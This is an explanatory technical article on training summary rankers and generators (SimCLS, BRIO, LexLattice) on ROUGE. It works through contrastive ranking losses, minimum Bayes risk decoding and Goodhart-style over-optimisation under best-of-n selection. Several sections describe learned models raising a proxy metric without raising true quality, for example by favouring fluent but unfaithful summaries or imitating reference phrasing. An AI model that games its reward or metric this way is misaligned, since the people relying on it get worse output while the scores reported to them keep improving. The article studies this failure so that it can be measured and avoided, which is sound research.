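# Training a ranker on ROUGE: when a learned selector optimises the metric instead of quality

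## How a summary ranker is trained on ROUGE scores

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that carries the main content of a longer one. Extractive systems copy sentences or paragraphs from the document, while abstractive systems write new sentences. An abstractive system usually uses a neural network, called the generator, that writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word. Many continuations are plausible at each step, so the generator can produce many different summaries of the same document. These summaries are called candidates, and the system has to choose one to output.

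By default, the generator chooses a summary using its own probabilities, and it chooses poorly. In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) generated 16 candidates for each article in CNN/DailyMail, a large dataset of news stories with human-written summaries. They scored each candidate by its word overlap with the human summary. The best candidate per article averaged 54.36 points out of 100 and the worst 33.17. The generator's ordinary output averaged 44.39, barely above the 43.98 of a candidate picked at random. A better way of choosing could therefore add up to ten points without changing the generator.

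Liu and Liu could identify the best candidate only because the dataset supplies a reference summary, the human-written text against which the scoring program compares each candidate. A new document has no reference. The usual remedy is a ranker, a model that scores candidates from the document alone and that learns to do so in advance, on documents whose references exist. The full procedure has four steps:

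1. The generator produces a set of candidates for every document in the training set. A common method is diverse beam search, which builds several summaries in parallel and penalises them for resembling one another.
2. A program compares each candidate with the reference summary and computes a score called ROUGE.
3. The program sorts the candidates by ROUGE, and that order becomes the ranker's training target. The ranker takes in the document and a candidate and returns a number. Training adjusts its weights until its numbers put the candidates in roughly the ROUGE order.
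4. For a new document, the generator again produces candidates, the ranker scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score.

The last step is best-of-n selection, which means generating n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. People exercise judgement in this procedure only when they write the reference. No one tells the ranker which of two candidates is the better summary, largely because of the cost. CNN/DailyMail has about 287,000 training articles, so at 16 candidates each, people would have to rank about 4.6 million summaries.

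### What ROUGE counts

ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. All are surface metrics, which match words without measuring meaning. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a candidate shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Each count gives two fractions. Precision is the share of the candidate's words (or pairs) that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words (or pairs) that also occur in the candidate. Summarisation papers mostly report the F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), and multiply it by 100.

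Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", which has eight words. Candidate A is "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday". Seven of its eight words match, since "the" occurs twice in both texts, so precision and recall are both 7/8 and ROUGE-1 is 87.5. Candidate B is "Councillors voted for the bridge". Only "the" and "bridge" match, so precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/8. The F1 score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.308, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 30.8.

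| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The council rejected the new bridge on Monday | No | 87.5 | 71.4 | 87.5 |
| B: Councillors voted for the bridge | Yes | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

Candidate A contradicts the news article but scores higher than candidate B on all three ROUGE measures. It lacks faithfulness, meaning that the source document does not support what it states. A ranker trained on this pair would learn to put A above B.

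The example is contrived, and how often real candidates differ in this way would have to be measured. Longer summaries make the problem harder to detect, though. The average CNN/DailyMail reference has 56 words. If a candidate of that length matched its reference except for one verb with the opposite meaning, it would lose less than two points of ROUGE-1.

### The contrastive ranking loss

To turn the sorted list into a training signal, the main systems of this kind use a contrastive ranking loss, a penalty that the ranker incurs whenever it fails to score the higher-ROUGE candidate of a pair above the other by a set margin. Number the candidates so that S₁ has the highest ROUGE score, S₂ the next highest, and so on. With f for the ranker's score and λ for the margin, the loss is

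$$L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

The loss sums over every pair of candidates. A pair adds nothing if the ranker already scores the candidate with the higher ROUGE score above the other by the required margin, which grows with the number of places between the two in the ROUGE ordering.

In an example with three candidates and a margin of 0.1, an untrained ranker might score S₁ at 0.60, S₂ at 0.75 and S₃ at 0.55, which puts the top two in the wrong order.

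| Pair | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ and S₂ | 0.75 − 0.60 + 0.1 | 0.25 |
| S₁ and S₃ | 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.2 | 0.15 |
| S₂ and S₃ | 0.55 − 0.75 + 0.1 = −0.10 | 0 |

The total loss is 0.40. The second pair is in the right order but still adds to the loss, because S₁ leads S₃ by only 0.05 and the required margin is 0.2. S₁ appears in both penalised pairs, so the next training step pushes its score up twice as hard as it pushes each of the other two down. Once the scores reach, say, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, the loss is zero and these candidates no longer affect training.

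The loss uses the ROUGE scores only to sort the candidates. It requires the same gap between the ranker's scores for S₁ and S₂ whether their ROUGE scores are 44.1 and 44.0 or 54 and 34. In the candidate sets of Liu and Liu, the best and worst of 16 candidates were about 21 points apart on average, so neighbouring candidates were about 1.4 points apart. Changing one word in a summary of average length lowers its ROUGE score by more than that. Much of the order that the loss enforces is therefore among candidates with nearly equal scores, where an accident of wording in the reference can decide which comes first.

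### A separate scorer: SimCLS

SimCLS generates candidate summaries with one pre-trained network, BART, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, and ranks them with another, RoBERTa. The ranker encodes the document and each candidate separately as lists of numbers, and the candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two encodings. Training thus moves the encodings of candidates with high ROUGE scores closer to that of their document. Liu and Liu set λ to 0.01, so the loss penalises the ranker unless it scores the best of 16 candidates by ROUGE at least 0.15 above the worst. They also added a term that penalises the ranker whenever it scores any candidate above the reference.

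The method slightly predates SimCLS. In *CoLo*, An, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trace it to MatchSum, a 2020 system that ranked extractive candidates in the same way. They also found that using a separate re-ranker reduced speed from about 42 summaries a second to about 7. The method does not require ROUGE; Liu and Liu note that any automatic metric, or human judgement, could be used to rank the candidates.

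On the CNN/DailyMail test set, SimCLS reached a ROUGE-1 of 46.67. Picking a candidate at random scored 43.98, and a perfect selector would have gained 10.4 points over that. SimCLS gained 2.7 of those points, or about 26 per cent. It did less well on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, where it raised the score of the generator PEGASUS from 47.10 to 47.61. Liu and Liu attribute this to the summaries being so short and freely worded that the candidates have little room to differ in content.

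### The generator as its own ranker: BRIO

A year later, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) dropped the second network in *BRIO*. They started from a weakness in maximum likelihood, the standard method for training generators, which raises the probability of the reference summary word by word. Its ideal end state gives the reference all the probability and every other summary none, so it doesn't rank one imperfect summary above another. To check this on BART, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the highest-ROUGE and lowest-ROUGE candidates for each article. The highest-ROUGE candidate was more probable in 54.8 per cent of cases, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

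BRIO applies the contrastive ranking loss to the generator's own probabilities. The score of a candidate S for a document D is its length-normalised log-probability:

$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_{t} \log p(s_t \mid D, S_{<t})}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

The numerator sums the log-probability of each word given the document and the words before it. Log-probabilities are negative, so every additional word lowers the sum, and short summaries would nearly always score highest without a correction. To correct for this, the sum is divided by the summary's length raised to the power α. For CNN/DailyMail α is 2, which more than compensates. If two candidates of 50 and 60 words each average −0.5 per word, their sums are −25 and −30, but dividing by 2,500 and 3,600 gives scores of −0.0100 and −0.0083, so the longer one scores higher. Such small differences help to explain why the margin that worked best here was only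 0.001.

A network trained on the ranking loss alone can score summaries but can no longer write them. Liu and colleagues used that version purely as a ranker, choosing among 16 candidates from BART. For the other version they kept the usual word-by-word training and added the ranking loss to it:

$$L_{\text{mul}} = L_{\text{xent}} + \gamma L_{\text{ctr}}$$

Here L_xent is the ordinary loss on the reference, L_ctr is the contrastive ranking loss, and γ sets the balance between them. ROUGE-1 rose with γ from 44.29 with no ranking loss to 46.01 at γ = 1 and 47.78 at γ = 100, then fell to 46.83 at γ = 1000. The published results use γ = 100.

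| System on CNN/DailyMail | How the ROUGE order enters | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | not at all | 44.29 | 21.17 | 41.09 |
| SimCLS | separate scorer picks a candidate | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 |
| BRIO as ranker | retrained generator picks a candidate | 47.28 | 22.93 | 44.15 |
| BRIO as generator | retrained generator writes the summary | 47.78 | 23.55 | 44.57 |

(BART scores 44.29 here and 44.39 in the SimCLS paper because each paper reports its own evaluation of BART.)

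These were the best published results on the dataset at the time. The ranker helped less on New York Times articles, where BRIO as a ranker raised ROUGE-1 only from 55.78 to 55.98 and slightly lowered ROUGE-2. BRIO as a generator reached a ROUGE-1 of 57.75 on the same articles.

The last two rows of the table describe different interventions. A ranker can only choose among texts that an ordinary generator has already written, so even one that chooses badly outputs something BART might have produced anyway. BRIO as a generator is not limited in this way, because its training builds the preference for high ROUGE into the probabilities it uses to write every sentence. A second round of training can strengthen that preference. When Liu and colleagues had the new generator produce fresh candidates, sorted those by ROUGE and trained on them again, the score rose to 48.01.

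Some effects of this pressure look like improvements that a reader would also want. The CNN/DailyMail references contain leftover web text, and 331 of the 11,490 in the test set include the phrase "click here". BART learned to reproduce the phrase and wrote it in 96 of its test summaries, while the BRIO generator never wrote it. Liu and colleagues think the likely cause is that candidates with the phrase seldom scored well on ROUGE, so training made them less probable.

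### How closely the ranker follows ROUGE

These models learned to predict ROUGE only weakly, though the results table could suggest otherwise. In a test of telling the best candidate from the worst, BART was right 54.8 per cent of the time and BRIO 79.6 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the test is easy, since the best candidates averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33.48. Even with a gap of about twenty points, BRIO ranked the worst one higher about a fifth of the time.

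Ordering a full set of candidates is harder. For each article, Liu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the model's scores for 16 candidates and their ROUGE-1 scores, then averaged the correlations across articles. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Scoring model | On its own candidates | On candidates from PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
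| BART | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| BRIO as generator | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These within-document correlations measure how closely two scores agree across candidates for the same document, which is the agreement that selection depends on. The figures may be slightly high, because Liu and colleagues chose the length exponent α for this test to maximise the correlation on their validation data. They did not publish the same measurement for the version of BRIO used only as a ranker.

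Such a weak correlation can produce gains of two or three points mostly because the candidates vary so much. If ROUGE and the ranker's score followed a joint normal distribution across candidates, a selector would capture a share of the available gain equal to its correlation with ROUGE. SimCLS captured about 26 per cent, which would imply a correlation of roughly 0.26, close to the 0.28 that BRIO showed on candidates from PEGASUS. The calculation is rough and mixes two systems, but it suggests that this generation of rankers achieved a correlation of about 0.25.

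A plausible explanation for the lower figure on BRIO's own candidates comes from An and colleagues. They argue that a single model trained both to write and to rank, using a fixed stock of candidates from its earlier state, learns to rank that stock, but that this skill does not fully carry over to the new texts it writes as training changes it. Their system draws fresh candidates from the changing model at every training step, which removes the separate ranker, and it reached 46.33 on CNN/DailyMail. BRIO's candidates may also be closer together in quality than those of PEGASUS, and so harder to order. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

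### Where ROUGE still trains models

SimCLS and BRIO date from just before large language models became the usual tool for summarisation, and ranking BART's output is no longer how one would build a general-purpose summariser. The contrastive loss is still used, but without ROUGE. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026), for example, uses BRIO's training method to teach small models from large models' summaries, but replaces the ROUGE ranking with a different one.

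ROUGE has also been used to train models that generate text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a text, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to produce texts that receive high rewards. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes how early work on text generation used overlap metrics such as ROUGE as the reward, and how researchers then added further losses and hand-made rewards to stop models from producing the right words without fluent sentences. Metrics that compare meaning, and later reward models trained on human preferences, replaced overlap metrics in most of this work.

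It persists in some specialised corners. The clearest recent case is a summariser for European Union legislation that Rittikar and Ramanna (2026), in *LexLattice*, published in September 2026. It selects whole paragraphs from legal acts in 24 languages, and ROUGE guides both stages of its training:

- In the first stage, a program builds a target selection for each act by starting from nothing and repeatedly adding the paragraph that most increases the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 against the reference. It stops when no paragraph helps any further, or at 40 paragraphs. A ranking loss then trains the model to reproduce the sequence in which the program picked them.
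- The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the mean of three ROUGE scores as the reward.

The second stage changed the scores little. On English texts, ROUGE-1 rose from 54.81 to 54.96 and ROUGE-2 fell from 24.64 to 24.57. Training on ROUGE is also comparatively safe in an extractive system, because a paragraph copied verbatim from a law cannot turn "approved" into "rejected". The summary can still mislead if it leaves out important paragraphs.

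A reward similar to ROUGE-L has also been used to train general-purpose assistants. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model extract key terms from a reference answer, about 15 per cent of its text, and reward a new answer according to the longest common subsequence of those terms. Automatic checks on style, such as length and formatting, supply the rest of the reward. For comparison, they also trained on plain BLEU, a surface metric from machine translation that resembles ROUGE. With a base model of three billion parameters, the BLEU reward raised the average over five benchmarks of open-ended instructions from 9.6 to 23.8. This was less than the 26.7 reached by ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the reference answers, on the same number of examples. The key-term reward reached 31.1.

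Other 2026 papers use ROUGE mainly as a baseline to improve on. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026), a paper on automatic CT scan reports, includes a model trained with ROUGE as its reward. That model scored 29.74 on the paper's F1 measure of report accuracy, compared with 39.11 for the paper's proposed method.

### Two proxies in a row

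Rittikar and Ramanna describe agreement with the target selection as "a proxy for the quantity we actually care about", meaning the quality of the final extract. Their second training stage is meant to optimise that quality directly, but its reward is ROUGE, which is also a measurable proxy for the quality people want.

Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's claim, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it.

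In a ranker of the SimCLS type, the ranker's score stands in for ROUGE, which in turn stands in for quality. If the ranker's score stops tracking ROUGE, the system selects candidates that the ranker scores highly but that have ordinary ROUGE scores, and anyone with a test set of references will notice. If ROUGE stops tracking quality, the reported results keep improving while the summaries get worse. This second failure is over-optimisation in the strict sense, which means selecting or training so hard on a proxy that the proxy still rises while true quality falls.

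The ROUGE gains on CNN/DailyMail cannot show whether the ranker learned to optimise ROUGE instead of quality, because ROUGE was also used to sort the training candidates. Detecting this requires a metric or human judgement that played no part in training or selection. The weak correlation between the ranker's scores and ROUGE does not settle the question either. A selector that captures a quarter of the available ROUGE gain optimises the metric much less strongly than a perfect one would, but a ranker without access to the reference can learn only the aspects of ROUGE that are predictable from the document and the candidate, and these may not be the aspects that track quality.

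## What such a ranker learns, and how selection can fail in theory

The reference summary is partly a matter of chance, since a second editor would have written a different one for the same article. Every candidate's ROUGE score would then have been different, even with the same candidates. A ranker takes only the document and the candidate as input, so it cannot determine which of the possible references the scoring program will use. At best, it can learn how well a candidate would score on average against the references that people might have written.

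### Expected ROUGE

The argument is simplest for a scorer that learns to predict the ROUGE number itself and incurs a penalty equal to the square of its error. Write D for the document, S for a candidate and Y for the reference, and treat Y as a random draw from the summaries that people might write of D. R(S, Y) is the candidate's ROUGE score. The scorer has to output one number f for each document and candidate, whatever Y turns out to be. Its average penalty is

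$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R(S,Y)-f)^2 \mid D,S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(R(S,Y)\mid D,S\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[R(S,Y)\mid D,S]-f\bigr)^2$$

The first term on the right is the variation in ROUGE from one possible reference to another. It does not contain f, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is zero when f equals the candidate's average ROUGE over the possible references, and positive otherwise. An ideal scorer therefore outputs this average, which is the candidate's expected ROUGE.

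Real scorers fall short of this. The datasets usually supply one reference per document, so the network has to infer the average from similar documents. Developers also tend to fine-tune the generator on the same documents they later use to train the ranker, so the generator's candidates for those documents may be closer to the references than its candidates for new documents.

Suppose an article covers both the cost and the route of a new bridge. There is a 60 per cent chance that the reference is about the cost and a 40 per cent chance that it is about the route. The generator has written three candidates, with these ROUGE scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

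| Candidate | If the reference is about cost (0.6) | If it is about the route (0.4) | Expected ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Route only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A little of both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The mixed summary has the highest expected ROUGE because the ranker doesn't know which reference the editor wrote, even though the summary is not the best match for either one. Some readers would find it more balanced than the other two summaries and others would find it vaguer, but expected ROUGE can't show which it is.

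Averaging over references makes ROUGE somewhat less arbitrary. A good paraphrase can score badly against one reference but still get credit in the average if enough editors would have worded it that way. Averaging doesn't correct errors that occur with every reference, such as the small penalty for a single verb with the opposite meaning.

### What the pairwise loss changes

The contrastive ranking loss uses only the order of the candidates, which changes the answer in the bridge example. ROUGE orders the summaries cost, mixed, route if the reference is about cost, and the reverse if it is about the route. When the loss of Liu and colleagues is averaged over the two orders, weighted by their probabilities, its minimum is 3.2λ. This occurs when the cost summary scores one margin λ above the mixed one, and the mixed one scores λ above the route summary. Any scoring that puts the mixed summary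 first, or tied with the cost summary, has an average loss of at least 3.6λ.

A ranker trained with the pairwise loss learns to choose the cost summary, because that loss depends mainly on how often each candidate comes out ahead. The cost summary beats the mixed one by 0.15 in 60 per cent of cases and loses to it by 0.25 in the other 40 per cent. The squared-error scorer takes the size of those differences into account and scores the mixed summary slightly higher.

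In this example, the change lowers expected ROUGE by one point on the usual 100-point scale. When the difference in ROUGE between two candidates varies symmetrically around its average, the candidate with the higher average ROUGE also scores higher more often than not, so both losses rank that pair the same way. Expected ROUGE is therefore a fair but inexact description of the training objective of SimCLS and BRIO.

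### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Researchers in machine translation have long chosen outputs by their expected metric score, under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), a paper on reranking translations, traces the method to work by Kumar and Byrne in 2004. "Risk" means expected loss, so the output with the lowest risk is the one with the highest expected score. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) writes the ideal choice as

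$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{human}}}\bigl[u(h, y)\bigr]$$

where 𝓗 is the set of candidates, u is the metric and P_human is the distribution of references that people would write. With ROUGE as u, this is the choice that an ideal squared-error scorer would make.

P_human is unknown, so the method uses the generator's own distribution instead. The system samples a set of outputs, treats each one as a reference, and averages every candidate's score against them. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) gives BLEU and COMET, a neural translation metric, as possible choices of u. The sampled outputs usually serve as the candidates too, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. A pool of 100 outputs requires 10,000 comparisons, while a trained ranker needs only 100 scores.

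*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several later text generation methods are special cases of minimum Bayes risk decoding, although the papers that introduced them do not mention it. A ranker trained on references is closely related, but it uses a network to estimate a candidate's expected metric score instead of computing it from samples. The main difference is that the ranker learns this expectation from human references, while minimum Bayes risk decoding takes it from the generator. If a generator makes the same mistake in most of its samples, minimum Bayes risk decoding scores a candidate higher for containing it, because the candidate then matches the other samples. A ranker may learn that references rarely contain the mistake. Neither method can correct a mistake that the metric does not penalise.

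### Two errors and the gain from best-of-n

The ranker's score for a candidate can differ from the candidate's quality because of prediction error and metric error. Prediction error is the gap between the ranker's score and the candidate's actual ROUGE score. Metric error is the gap between that ROUGE score and the candidate's quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make a similar distinction for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which output people prefer. In their experiments, a large reward model replaces human judgement and labels the training data for smaller ones. The experiments can therefore show the harm done when a small model fails to match its labels, but not the harm done when the labels fail to match what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and it is more serious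 for a ROUGE ranker, whose labels come from counting words.

A simple model shows how the two errors combine. Suppose that, across the candidates for one document, the ranker's score and some other measure have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. A candidate whose ranker score is x then has an expected value of ρx on the other measure. Best-of-n selection picks the highest of n ranker scores, so the expected gain is

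$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\max \text{ of } n \text{ standard normals}]$$

The expected maximum is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. It grows slowly with n, so going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

The published numbers for SimCLS and BRIO imply a correlation of roughly 0.25 between the ranker and ROUGE. Suppose, for illustration, that ROUGE has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. If the ranker's errors in predicting ROUGE are unrelated to ROUGE's errors in measuring quality, the correlation between the ranker and quality is the product of the two correlations, 0.075.

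| Candidates | Expected maximum | Gain in ROUGE | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Gains are measured in standard deviations across candidates for the same document. ROUGE rises 3.3 times as much as quality at every n. With 16 candidates, a reader who could perceive quality perfectly would prefer the ranker's choice to a randomly chosen candidate about 54 per cent of the time, so a human evaluation would need a great many comparisons to detect the improvement in quality.

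The correlations must be calculated among candidates for the same document. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) illustrates this with a different kind of selector, a language model that scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to one prompt. Selecting answers by the model's scores achieved 21.0 per cent of the gain from perfect selection. The normal formula predicts 27 per cent, which is fairly close given that the scores were far from normal, with about two thirds of the pairs tied.

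The weakest step in the calculation is multiplying the two correlations, which assumes that, among candidates with the same ROUGE score, the ranker's score carries no further information about quality. Without this assumption, correlations of 0.25 and 0.3 are compatible with a correlation between the ranker's score and quality anywhere from −0.85 to nearly 1.

A ranker's correlation with quality could be higher or lower than the product of its correlation with ROUGE and ROUGE's correlation with quality. If which reference the dataset happens to contain is unrelated to quality, a ranker that learns expected ROUGE filters out noise that the ROUGE score still contains. Suppose such a ranker predicted expected ROUGE perfectly and had a correlation of 0.5 with ROUGE against the single reference, and that this ROUGE score had a correlation of 0.3 with quality. The ranker's correlation with quality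 would then be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, four times the product of 0.15. But a ranker may mostly learn features such as typical length and stock phrasing, which are easy to predict from the text and may do little for a reader. Its correlation with quality could then be below the product, or negative.

### Slower gains, a plateau or a decline

In all the normal examples with a positive correlation, quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never stops rising. Over-optimisation strictly means that quality falls, though people often use the term for this slower rise too. Choosing from more candidates still helps while quality is rising, wastes computation once quality levels off, and does harm once quality starts to fall.

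Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures into four types by mechanism, and the types help to separate these outcomes.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs with every imperfect proxy, because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy's favour. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and an independent error are both normally distributed, an output's expected advantage in quality is its proxy advantage multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). With equal variances, an output that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. The fraction is always positive, so this mechanism alone slows the rise in expected quality but never reverses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. A uniform discount corrects the quality forecast but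 leaves the candidates in the same order, so the system still outputs the same summary.

**Extremal** failure occurs when strong selection reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model can learn that longer is better at any length, and selection then favours answers that are too long. They expect extremal failure to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

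In a **causal** failure, the optimiser changes the proxy by some means other than achieving the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. A summary that covers the main events tends to have both high overlap with the references and high quality, but a generator can also raise its overlap by imitating the references' phrasing, which may leave quality unchanged or make it worse.

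**Adversarial** failure occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. A ranker that chooses among a frozen summariser's outputs does not face this problem, because the summariser generates them without any information about the ranker.

### Which errors make quality fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for a decline under best-of-n. Rank all the outputs that a generator might produce for one prompt by proxy score, and let u run from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average quality of outputs at rank u. The expected quality of the selected output is

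$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor n u^(n−1) puts more weight on the top ranks as n grows. With 16 candidates, half of the selected outputs come from the top 4.2 per cent of the distribution, and with 100 candidates, half come from the top 0.7 per cent. If Q never decreases, neither does V, so choosing from more candidates can reduce quality only if outputs near the top of the proxy's ranking are worse, on average, than outputs somewhat below them.

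Whether this happens depends on whether extreme scores come from high quality or from large errors in the proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as quality plus an independent error, and calculate how the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If large errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, expected quality keeps rising, without limit if quality is unbounded. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, nearly all the highest scores come from large errors, and expected quality returns to the average of unselected outputs.

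Gui and colleagues work out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit:

| Error in the proxy | Quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises, then levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Can rise at first, then returns to the average |
| Normal, but widest for poor outputs | Can end below the average |

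El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same pattern for the independent cases in a slightly different model. For heavy-tailed errors, they also suggest a rule of thumb that the top fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. Even at a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half of the options, and at 0.99, at least about 14 per cent. For the weak correlations typical of summary rankers, the formula gives a fraction above one, so the rule offers no guidance.

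Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. Dropping it matters less when everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality have variance a, the error variance b, and the two a covariance of c. The expected quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is then approximately

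$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

If the proxy and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated overall, expected quality keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stronger, even if the proxy's error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign Goodhart" for the case where quality keeps rising while its correlation with the proxy within the selected group shrinks towards zero. A weak correlation among the top-scoring candidates is therefore not evidence that selection has started to do harm.

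Outside the normal case, dependence between error and quality can reverse the usual lessons about tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. Selection drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct another example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality. Only the heaviness of its tail varies, and because the tail is heaviest for the worst outputs, selection makes quality fall without limit.

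The last row of the table seems the most relevant to summaries. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse it for outputs that are either correct or incorrect, with normally distributed scores in each group. Correct outputs have the higher mean score, but incorrect ones have the wider spread. With few candidates the means decide, and selection helps. With many candidates the winner comes from the far end of one group or the other, where the wider spread prevails, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. Equating the approximate highest scores of the two groups gives a turnover at

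$$n^{*} = e^{(\Delta\mu/\Delta\sigma)^2/2}$$

where Δμ is the lead of the correct outputs in mean score, and Δσ is the amount by which the standard deviation of the incorrect outputs' scores exceeds that of the correct ones. If the means differ by 0.5 and the standard deviations by 0.2, the formula gives about 23 candidates. It relies on an approximation that overstates the maximum of a small sample. With the exact expected maximum, the two groups draw level at about 100 outputs each. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.1, the formula gives about 270,000 candidates, which no summariser would generate. The same mechanism can thus be a practical danger or irrelevant, depending on a small difference in spread.

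The scores of unfaithful summaries could plausibly vary more than those of faithful ones. Some unfaithful summaries are garbled and have little overlap with any reference, while others copy the likely wording almost exactly but get one fact wrong. If their scores do vary more, a large enough pool would favour the second kind. The theory doesn't establish that they do, so this would have to be measured for each ranker and generator.

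ROUGE has a maximum of 100, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in their model. The bound offers less protection under best-of-n, because only the order of the scores matters. An increasing function could squeeze a heavy-tailed score into the range from 0 to 100 without changing which candidate wins. Selection can also fail when the proxy ranks outputs well on average. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were widest for poor outputs, selection failed although the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83 per cent. With real reward models on checkable tasks, they found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.

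### Why a fixed pool limits the damage

How often the generator produces bad outputs limits the harm that a ranker can do. An output that the generator produces with probability p wins among n independent samples with probability at most np. Suppose one output in a hundred has a flaw that always earns it the top score. A flawed output then wins 4 per cent of the time with 4 candidates, 15 per cent with 16, and 63 per cent with 100. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a proxy goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of its ranking, the effect on average quality is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the range of quality. With δ = 0.001, this is 1.6 per cent for 16 candidates and 63 per cent for 1,000. A test with 16 candidates therefore gives almost no information about what would happen with 1,000.

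These figures assume independent samples. Summarisation systems often use diverse beam search, whose candidates depend on one another and come from the more probable part of the generator's distribution, so the figures are only a rough guide for those systems.

Selection from a small pool also keeps the ranker on familiar ground. It scores the kind of text it saw in training, and *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues measure how far optimisation moves a system from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

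$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 1.8 for 16 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and only about 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the divergence in their experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

However, Gao and colleagues warn against using this divergence to compare the two methods. At the same proxy score, the relationship between proxy and true reward looked similar for both. A fixed pool is safer mainly because it limits how high the proxy score can go. A ranker with 16 mediocre summaries has to output one of them. Training the generator removes that limit, because it can make a high-scoring kind of text common even if the original model almost never wrote it.

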